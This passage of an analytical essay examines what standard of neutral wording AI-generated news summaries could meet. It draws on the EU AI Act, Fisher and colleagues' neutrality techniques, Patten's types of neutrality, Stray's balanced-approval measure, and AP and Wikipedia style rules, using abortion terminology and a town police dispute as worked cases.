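| The system uses a banned technique | Doubtful, since nobody intended to manipulate | Plausible |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Unlikely for one word | Plausible if summaries hide important facts |
| It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Possible for a few people, but hard to prove | Possible, but still hard to prove |
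| It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely | Unclear |

Readers can see a loaded word, so it is not subliminal in the ordinary sense. It may still influence them without their noticing, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky think their metaphors did. But the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and much ordinary political language is persuasive.

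The act's ban covers techniques with the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a company doesn't have to have intended the distortion. But the technique itself must still be subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative, so the ban probably doesn't cover accidental slant, such as a label that a model learned from newspapers.

Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. Recital 29, which explains the ban, mentions important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. A reader who becomes slightly more favourable to hiring police officers has suffered none of these. The recital also mentions harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could try to argue that the effects of millions of summaries add up to significant harm, but it would need evidence about repeated exposure that researchers don't yet have.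 The Yale experiment measured opinions, not decisions or harm.

The ban could therefore cover word choice only in an extreme case, such as a hidden campaign of deceptive summaries that led people to refuse a medical treatment they needed. Another part of the act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or how people vote. A campaign's persuasion tool could fall into that category, but an assistant that summarizes the news for everyone has a different intended use, even if its word choice helps one party.

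## Which standard of neutral wording is coherent

Developers and governments now ask for neutral wording without defining it, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Perhaps nobody has found the right definition yet, or perhaps none exists because a neutral summary is impossible.

### The impossibility argument

The case against neutral summaries has three premises and a conclusion:

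1. A summary has to select facts and name the things it mentions.
2. Contested matters often have no name that all sides accept.
3. A summary that uses a name one side rejects favours the other side.
4. Therefore every summary of a contested matter favours someone.

The first premise is right about selection, since a thirty-word summary of a forty-sentence article must leave things out. It is less convincing about names, because a writer can often avoid the disputed one. ABC News' *Ruling* describes a 2024 proposal to allow abortion in Arizona until a fetus could survive outside the womb, typically at around 24 weeks, with some later exceptions. A summary could say that the amendment "would allow abortion until about the 24th week of pregnancy, and later in some cases", which avoids both "fetus" and "unborn child" while losing little information.

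The second premise is true, but "often" can't support a conclusion about every summary. Both sides in the town can accept "reported thefts" and "ten officers", and most words in most summaries are just as acceptable to both sides. The premises therefore show at most that some summaries favour someone through the names they use. A defender of the argument could reply that every summary also leaves facts out. But leaving out a fact favours a side only if the fact bears on the dispute, and much of a long article doesn't.

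Whether the third premise is true depends on what "favours" means. A name can annoy one group without helping its opponents, and sometimes both sides reject the same name. If "favours" means changing readers' opinions, the premise is true of only some names. In the 2007 survey experiment on immigration, "amnesty" clearly changed people's answers, while "illegal" and "undocumented" had no detectable effect.

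### Neutrality by degrees

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that anyone who values neutrality already prefers tolerance and civility to their opposites. They also argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, that staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger, and that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a choice or be certain of the intention behind it. AI adds technical obstacles, since people with their own leanings write the training text and rate the answers. A model's output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

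Some of these points matter less for wording than for policy. A council that compromises by hiring five officers has taken a position, but a summary can report that some residents want ten officers and others want none without recommending five. The point about tolerance is correct, but Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, explains why it doesn't rule out neutrality. People often have non-neutral reasons for staying neutral in a particular dispute. In his example, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. A news site might likewise want neutral summaries so that supporters of both parties will subscribe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* notes that a neutrality principle based on certain values can't require neutrality about all values. Such a principle could still require neutrality about police hiring.

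Fisher and colleagues don't think developers should give up. They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Applied to the town's dispute, they would look like this:

| Technique | What the assistant or its developer would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to summarize the dispute | The user learns nothing |
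| Avoidance | Explain how councils hire police officers | The user's question goes unanswered |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view of the thefts | Long answers, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | Add a note that the summary leans towards hiring | The lean remains |
| Uniform neutrality | Give every user the same summary | No allowance for what a user needs |
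| Reflective neutrality | Match each user's own leaning | Users hear what they already believe |
| System transparency | Publish the assistant's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Rely on rival assistants to give other accounts | Users may find the contradictions confusing |

Fisher and colleagues used their own judgement to mark each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. Uniform neutrality earned four of the five marks, missing only users' control, and the other techniques earned three each. That high score does not guarantee neutral wording. They define uniform neutrality formally as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that a model M gives about the same answer to a request x whether the information about the user is K or L. An assistant that told everybody about "criminals" preying on the town would satisfy this definition.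 The researchers accept that such a system could still give slanted answers.

Even avoidance can imply a view. Fisher and colleagues point out that if a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as approval of 30%. The eight techniques concern which views an assistant presents and to whom, so a developer who adopted any of them would still need a way to choose between "thieves" and "criminals".

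### Aim, justification and effect

Philosophers have asked a similar question about governments, which many liberals think should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. Patten distinguishes several meanings of neutrality. A government violates neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy to make one way of life more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification if its basic reason for the policy is a judgement about how valuable some way of life is. It violates neutrality of effect if it can expect the policy to help some ways of life more than others, compared with a suitable baseline.

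Under a standard based on aim or justification, too many slanted choices qualify as neutral. Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official only because they expect this to strengthen respect for the state. They have no view on whether the religion is true, yet most people would say that the state has taken sides. Similarly, if a news site told its assistant to write "death tax" because the phrase attracts more clicks, its summaries would be slanted even though its motive was commercial. Aim is also hard to establish for an assistant, since a model that picked up a label from crime news has no purpose that anyone can examine.

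Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares how much a policy itself helps or hinders each side, whatever the motive. *Liberalism and Neutrality*, a philosophical study of state support for religion, instead finds neutrality of justification or aim the most plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though the philosopher Steven Wall thinks they do so too quickly.

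For summaries, these ideas and the working rules of editors suggest six possible standards:

| Standard | A summary is neutral if |
|---|---|
| Uncharged vocabulary | none of its words expresses approval or disapproval |
| Fidelity to the source | it leans exactly as far as its source does |
| Equal treatment | it would describe the same conduct in the same way on either side |
| Acceptance by each side | people on each side agree that it represents them fairly |
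| Equal effect | it moves readers towards neither side |
| Proportionate weight | it gives each claim the prominence that the evidence supports |

### Uncharged words and faithful ones

Most people who ask for neutral terms probably mean uncharged vocabulary. Wikipedia's editors follow a version of this standard. They write that someone "said" something rather than "claimed" it, because "claimed" can suggest that the person is lying. But an article can keep a widely used name such as "Boston Massacre", even though the name implies a judgement, because readers would not recognize a milder one.

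The standard works well for pairs like "claimed" and "said", where one word is clearly safer. It works less well when readers disagree about which words are charged, because it can't settle a dispute in which each side considers its own word the ordinary one. A text can also mislead without containing any charged words. People who read the bland phrase "officer-involved shooting" blamed the officer less than people who were told directly that an officer had killed a man.

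Fidelity avoids the first weakness by using the source's own wording as the reference point. A developer can measure it as the source-relative shift, and a user who asks what an article contains is entitled to a shift close to zero. But an accurate summary of a slanted article is slanted, so fidelity is a standard of accuracy more than of neutrality. It also conflicts with the standard of avoiding charged vocabulary. A summary that replaces a source's "condemned" with "criticized" is less charged but also less faithful, which is why researchers disagree about whether toned-down summaries are an improvement.

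### Equal treatment and the names of the two camps

Developers' paired tests are based on equal treatment, the standard closest to Patten's neutrality of treatment. A summary fails this standard if it calls one mayor "principled" and the other "stubborn" for the same refusal. The standard is practical because a summary only has to use the same word for both mayors, even if that word isn't perfectly neutral.

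This standard works less well when the two sides are doing different things and so need different names. The AP tells journalists to call the two camps in the abortion dispute "anti-abortion" and "abortion-rights", according to The Blaze's *'Don't use pro-life, pro-choice or pro-abortion'*. The Blaze, a conservative news site, thinks the rule adopts the language of abortion's advocates. The two names do differ in form, since one describes what people oppose and the other describes a right that people support.

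At least two other pairs do match. A writer could give each camp the name it chose for itself, "pro-life" and "pro-choice", or describe both by their view of the law, as "opponents of legal abortion" and "supporters of legal abortion". Equal treatment rules out calling one camp by its own name and the other by its enemies' name for it. It doesn't determine which matching pair to use, though each would give readers a different impression. The standard is therefore necessary but incomplete, because an assistant could pass every paired test with badly chosen pairs.

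### Acceptance and the power to object

Under an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors were to represent every side of a dispute fairly and not to "insinuate that any one side is correct". Larry Sanger, who co-founded the encyclopedia, wrote that readers should not be able to tell which side an article's authors are on. In a separate list of principles, he adds that all sides should agree that a neutral text represents them fairly. He thinks many Wikipedians later abandoned neutrality.

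Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a way to measure acceptance. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, given that it may also include others. The best answer has the highest approval that both sides can reach equally, which Stray calls maximum equal approval.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defined the idea formally and tested it. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest value of:

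> |s₁ − s₂|

The researchers took 200 questions on 20 disputed issues from Reddit posts and collected eight AI answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from different models, two argued for one side, and a "balanced" one gave each side a short paragraph. In all, 7,434 Americans rated answers without knowing where they came from. These are some of the average approval scores:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
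|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's ordinary answers were about as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less, so on these averages Grok's answers are not on the frontier. When the researchers applied the rule to each issue separately, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20. People who disagree about an issue can therefore often agree on a good answer, which is the best evidence that acceptance is a workable goal.

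The balanced answer did worse on some issues. It got 26% less approval from conservatives on abortion, and 14% less from liberals on moving police funding to social services, than an answer arguing their own side. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people disapproving of any inclusion of the other side. One participant, writing about school vouchers, said the other side was simply wrong. When the researchers asked whether the answer was fair, rather than whether people approved of it, the average loss was 2% or less.

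A standard that requires every side's consent gives each side a veto. Maximum equal approval is less strict, but it still rewards whoever objects most. Suppose researchers test two wordings, and people on side 2 rate them first honestly and then as hard bargainers:

| | Side 1 approves | Side 2 approves, honestly | Side 2 approves, bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording X | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Wording Y | 60% | 75% | 75% |

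With honest ratings, the gap is 10 points for X and 15 for Y, so X wins. If side 2 withholds approval from X, X's gap grows to 40 points and Y wins, as side 2 wanted. People paid to take a single survey have little reason to rate dishonestly. Campaign groups would have plenty of reason to do so if they knew that a company was training its assistant on such ratings.

Sincere anger has the same effect as bargaining. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Their low ratings would pull the wording towards them whether or not their complaints were justified. Stray and colleagues hope that people will object mostly to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards the truth, but they leave this for future research. They tested only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions,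 not questions of fact.

A standard of neutrality also has to specify who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from voting theory. If an answer has room for k positions and the population is n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should have its position represented. In a town of 10,000 adults, a summary with room for two positions would have to include any view shared by at least 5,000 people, and one with room for four would have to include any view shared by at least 2,500. The rule is clear and depends on how many people hold a view, not on how plausible the view seems. However, it allows a shorter summary to leave out a larger minority.

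### Why equal effect needs a baseline

Stray explains that if a developer took equal effect literally and trained a model never to change anybody's voting intention, the model would have to argue back, hide facts or lie whenever accurate information threatened to change someone's mind. If the true number of thefts made residents of the town more supportive of hiring officers, a summary with no effect would have to omit the number or offset it with something else. Equal effect still looks attractive because people worry about slanted summaries influencing readers.

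A change in opinion is therefore not by itself evidence of slant. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models moved people's voting intentions by up to two percentage points towards Joe Biden. Whether this was a fault depends on why it happened. Good arguments may have persuaded people, or the models may have left out important facts.

A more modest version compares the summary with a baseline text instead of requiring no effect at all. Suppose 50% of people who have read nothing about the town support hiring, compared with 53% of those who read a summary and 56% of those who read the full article. The summary moved readers 3 points towards hiring compared with no text, but 3 points away from it compared with the article. To choose between these results, a researcher has to decide whether the article was neutral, which is the kind of question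 the standard was supposed to answer. The Yale experiment had this problem with Wikipedia.

A wording's effect on readers is still useful as a warning sign. If two summaries contain the same facts and one moves readers 5 points further, the wording caused the difference and an editor should look at it, though the experiment can't show which of the two is neutral.

### Weight in proportion to evidence

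Editors use rules about weight because strictly equal space would give half of an article on the shape of the earth to people who think it is flat. Wikipedia's editors give each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources and leave out the views of tiny minorities. The BBC aims for "due" impartiality, and in 2011 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the broadcaster, warned that setting an opposing view against a scientific consensus can create a false balance.

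For questions of fact, this is the best of the six standards, and it can override the others. A summary should not make one side's false claim sound plausible to win that side's approval. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues note that information quality may differ between political viewpoints, so treating them equally could mean including worse information from one of them.

But "weight" can mean different things. Suppose 70% of a town's residents believe that outsiders commit most of the thefts, while police records show that outsiders commit 10% of them. Judged by the evidence, the belief deserves very little weight, but Stray and colleagues' rule about sides would give it a lot. Under Wikipedia's rule, its weight would depend on what reliable sources had published, and people dispute which sources are reliable. Israel (2023), in *Media Style Guide Pushes Abortion Propaganda Over Accurate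 Reporting*, objects that the AP often relies on the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, whose authority she disputes.

Evidence also helps show whether a claim is true, but not whether it matters. The town's article reports that police link many thefts to a few repeat offenders. It gives only the date and reason for the youth programme's closing, and no evidence that the closing caused any thefts. A summary that weighted causes by evidence would therefore put the repeat offenders first. But the closing may still deserve a mention, because voters judging the council might want to know about it.

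### Three hard cases

The standards conflict most clearly when someone applies all six to the same words. The leaflet in the last column is invented. In it, campaigners for more police in the town claim that "predators" rule the streets, and they don't mention the youth programme.

| Standard | "Fetus" or "unborn child" | "Anti-abortion" | The leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncharged vocabulary | Each side calls the other's term charged | Disputed | Drop "predators" |
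| Fidelity | Use the source's term | Use the source's term | Keep "predators" |
| Equal treatment | Use one term in every article | Needs a matching name for the other camp | Treat an opposing leaflet the same way |
| Acceptance | Probably neither term | Some of those it describes object | Mention the youth programme |
| Equal effect | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |
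| Proportionate weight | Settles the stage of pregnancy only | Settles whether the name is accurate | Say which claims have support |

Hollywood, Health & Society's *Language of Abortion* (2025), a guide for storytellers, calls "unborn child" medically inaccurate and recommends "embryo" or "fetus". Resolve Philly's *Reporting on Abortion* gives journalists similar advice. In August 2024, however, the Arizona Supreme Court let an official voter pamphlet refer to a fetus as an "unborn human being". ABC News reports that the court sided with Republican lawmakers and that supporters of abortion rights quickly criticized the decision.

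"Fetus" is the medical term for a stage of development that begins after about eight weeks of pregnancy. Medical evidence can't show that "child" is wrong as a moral description, which is how opponents of abortion use the word. The guide for storytellers also recommends neutral language as a way to reduce the stigma around abortion. The word it recommends may be a good one, and the guide would do well if judged on vocabulary alone. It would fail a test of aim, because its purpose is not neutral between the two sides.

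A sensible rule would be to avoid both "fetus" and "unborn child" where the sentence allows it, as with the Arizona amendment. Where it doesn't, "fetus" is the better default for a medical fact, and "unborn child" belongs in a sentence about what opponents of abortion believe. Following the wording of the law helps with "estate tax", but here it would let whichever party wrote the statute choose the term.

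"Anti-abortion" is an accurate term that many of the people it describes reject. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, rejects the AP's terms for both camps. It regards "anti-abortion" as an attempt by the left to shape how people see the movement, and argues that "abortion-rights" implies a right that doesn't exist. The second objection is stronger because "abortion-rights" may presuppose that the right exists. The phrase can also mean that its supporters want such a right, as with "animal-rights campaigner", but "supporters of legal abortion" avoids the ambiguity and is only one word longer. "Opponents of legal abortion" is slightly more exact than "anti-abortion", since some people think abortion is wrong but still want it to be legal.

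The AP draws criticism from more than one side. Geonzon (2023), in *Right-wing media are freaking out about new AP stylebook guidance on abortion*, welcomed the changes as more accurate and asked for more of them. Complaints from both sides don't prove that editors have found the middle, though editors sometimes treat them as proof, because a text can be unfair to two groups at once. The content of the complaints is better evidence than their number.

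The leaflet is easier to handle once it is clear what the user wants. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, judge neutrality by looking at the request and the answer together. Under their rules, an assistant may argue one side when a user asks it to, and it fails if it refuses. A request to summarize the leaflet calls for its contents, attributed to the campaigners: "Campaigners say 'predators' rule the streets and call for ten more officers." A request to explain the town's dispute calls for other sources as well. It would be a mistake to explain the dispute by summarizing only the leaflet, or to leave out the campaigners and report the predators as fact.

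### A combined standard

None of the six standards is enough alone, but parts of them fit together into four rules for wording:

1. Use a plain description where one exists.
2. Where none exists, use the sides' own labels and say whose they are.
3. Apply the same rules to every side.
4. Disclose the choice.

A plain description is one that people on both sides would accept as true, even if they would have preferred another. An objection counts if it identifies a false statement, a misleading implication or a case where the other side got better treatment, but neither side can veto an accurate word because it dislikes it. The combined standard drops equal effect as a definition of neutrality and relies on proportionate weight for questions of fact.

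The AP already follows some of these rules. Resolve Philly reports that the agency tells journalists not to write "late-term abortion", because obstetricians use "late term" for the week that begins at 41 weeks of pregnancy, when abortions don't happen. Giving the number of weeks is plainer and more informative. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that also published Israel's article, complains that the AP prefers "cardiac activity" to "heartbeat". A number would help here too. A summary can say how many weeks into pregnancy a ban applies, then report what its supporters call it.

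Another AP rule shows why consistency matters. Journalists who write "anti-abortion center" should explain that these places are often known as "crisis pregnancy centers", in quotation marks. Readers learn both names, but only one is in quotation marks, which can suggest doubt. A description such as "centres that offer pregnancy services and encourage people not to have abortions" would not need them.

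Attribution needs care for the same reason. "Police say thefts rose" sounds less certain than "thefts rose", so attributing one side's established facts while stating the other's directly would slant the summary. Goldfarb and colleagues count such uneven attribution as a failure under their rules. Wikipedia's editors attribute opinions but state undisputed facts directly.

For the town, the four rules could produce this:

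> Reported thefts rose from 500 to 560 in a year, and police link many to a few repeat offenders. The council, which closed a youth programme the year before, will vote on hiring ten officers.

This summary is five words longer than Summary B. It uses "reported thefts" in place of both "criminals" and "offending", and it has no metaphors comparing the thieves to predators or the thefts to a disease. It attributes the link to the police, who drew it. It names the council as the body that closed the programme but doesn't claim that the closure caused anything. A supporter of the hiring might still want the programme left out, and an opponent might want the repeat offenders left out, but neither could call the sentences false. A short note could add, "The article gives no evidence on whether the closure affected thefts."

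Each rule suggests a test:

| Rule | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Plain description | Ask people on both sides to mark anything false or misleading and explain why |
| Attributed labels | Check that the person or group named really used the label in the source |
| Same rules for every side | Swap the parties in an article, summarize both versions and compare the words |
| Disclosure | Give outsiders the published rules and see whether they can predict the labels in new summaries |

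The third test needs many articles. Even if a model treats both versions alike in 100 swapped pairs, the true rate of unequal treatment could still be as high as about 3%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n when a test finds no failures in n tries. The fourth test requires more than a published list of preferred terms. An assistant whose developer publishes one would still fail if its labels depended on which words the user typed.

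Disclosing a list of terms is mainly useful to people who want to check the assistant or object to its choices. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a system's leanings and where they may come from, but they cite evidence that models can influence even people who know about the bias. Warnings didn't reduce the shift in the autocomplete experiments either.

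Some evidence suggests that people can apply detailed rules consistently. Goldfarb and colleagues, all affiliated with the evaluation group Forum AI, interviewed senior experts and turned their reasoning into named rules with examples. Some rules include a substitution or removal test. In the town example, someone applying a removal test might delete "Criminals are preying on the town" from Summary A and check which fact the reader has lost. Two other experts then judged whether about 160 answers were neutral, and their agreement was 0.72 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. They agreed less about which way an answer leaned (0.65, just below the researchers' own minimum of 0.67). An LLM judge built on the rules reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' final verdicts on neutrality.

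A general definition seems to work less well. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used one that combined fair and proportional coverage, unpersuasive language, the separation of fact from opinion, and an even tone. When four models rated encyclopedia articles for neutrality, their ratings had an alpha of only 0.42 for Wikipedia and 0.38 for Grokipedia. This may be because the parts of the definition can conflict and each model weighed them differently. The two studies had different raters, texts and scales, though, so the gap doesn't prove that written rules caused the better agreement. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that another panel of experts might have agreed on different verdicts.

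### Who decides what is plain?

The most serious objection to the combined standard is that plain descriptions can take sides. Both sides of the abortion dispute would accept that an abortion ends a pregnancy. But opponents of abortion believe that it also kills a child, and for them that is the central fact. A rule that keeps only what everybody accepts will leave that out, and the resulting sentence will suit people who think nothing important is missing. The same problem arises whenever one side's case rests on a fact or moral claim that the other denies. Someone still has to decide whether the plain description is enough, and that person will have their own views.

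The second rule addresses part of this. A summary can add that opponents regard abortion as killing a child and that supporters regard it as a woman's own decision. This restores what the plain description left out, endorses neither view, and treats the two sides alike. The addition takes about twenty words, which is very little in a summary of eight hundred words but may leave too little room in one of thirty to explain what the new law does.

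The combined standard is therefore still useful for reducing slant and opening the remaining choices to criticism, but it can't guarantee neutral wording at every length and on every subject. When a summary is too short to cover both the law and the moral dispute, a developer has to decide in advance which comes first and apply that decision regardless of which party proposed the law.
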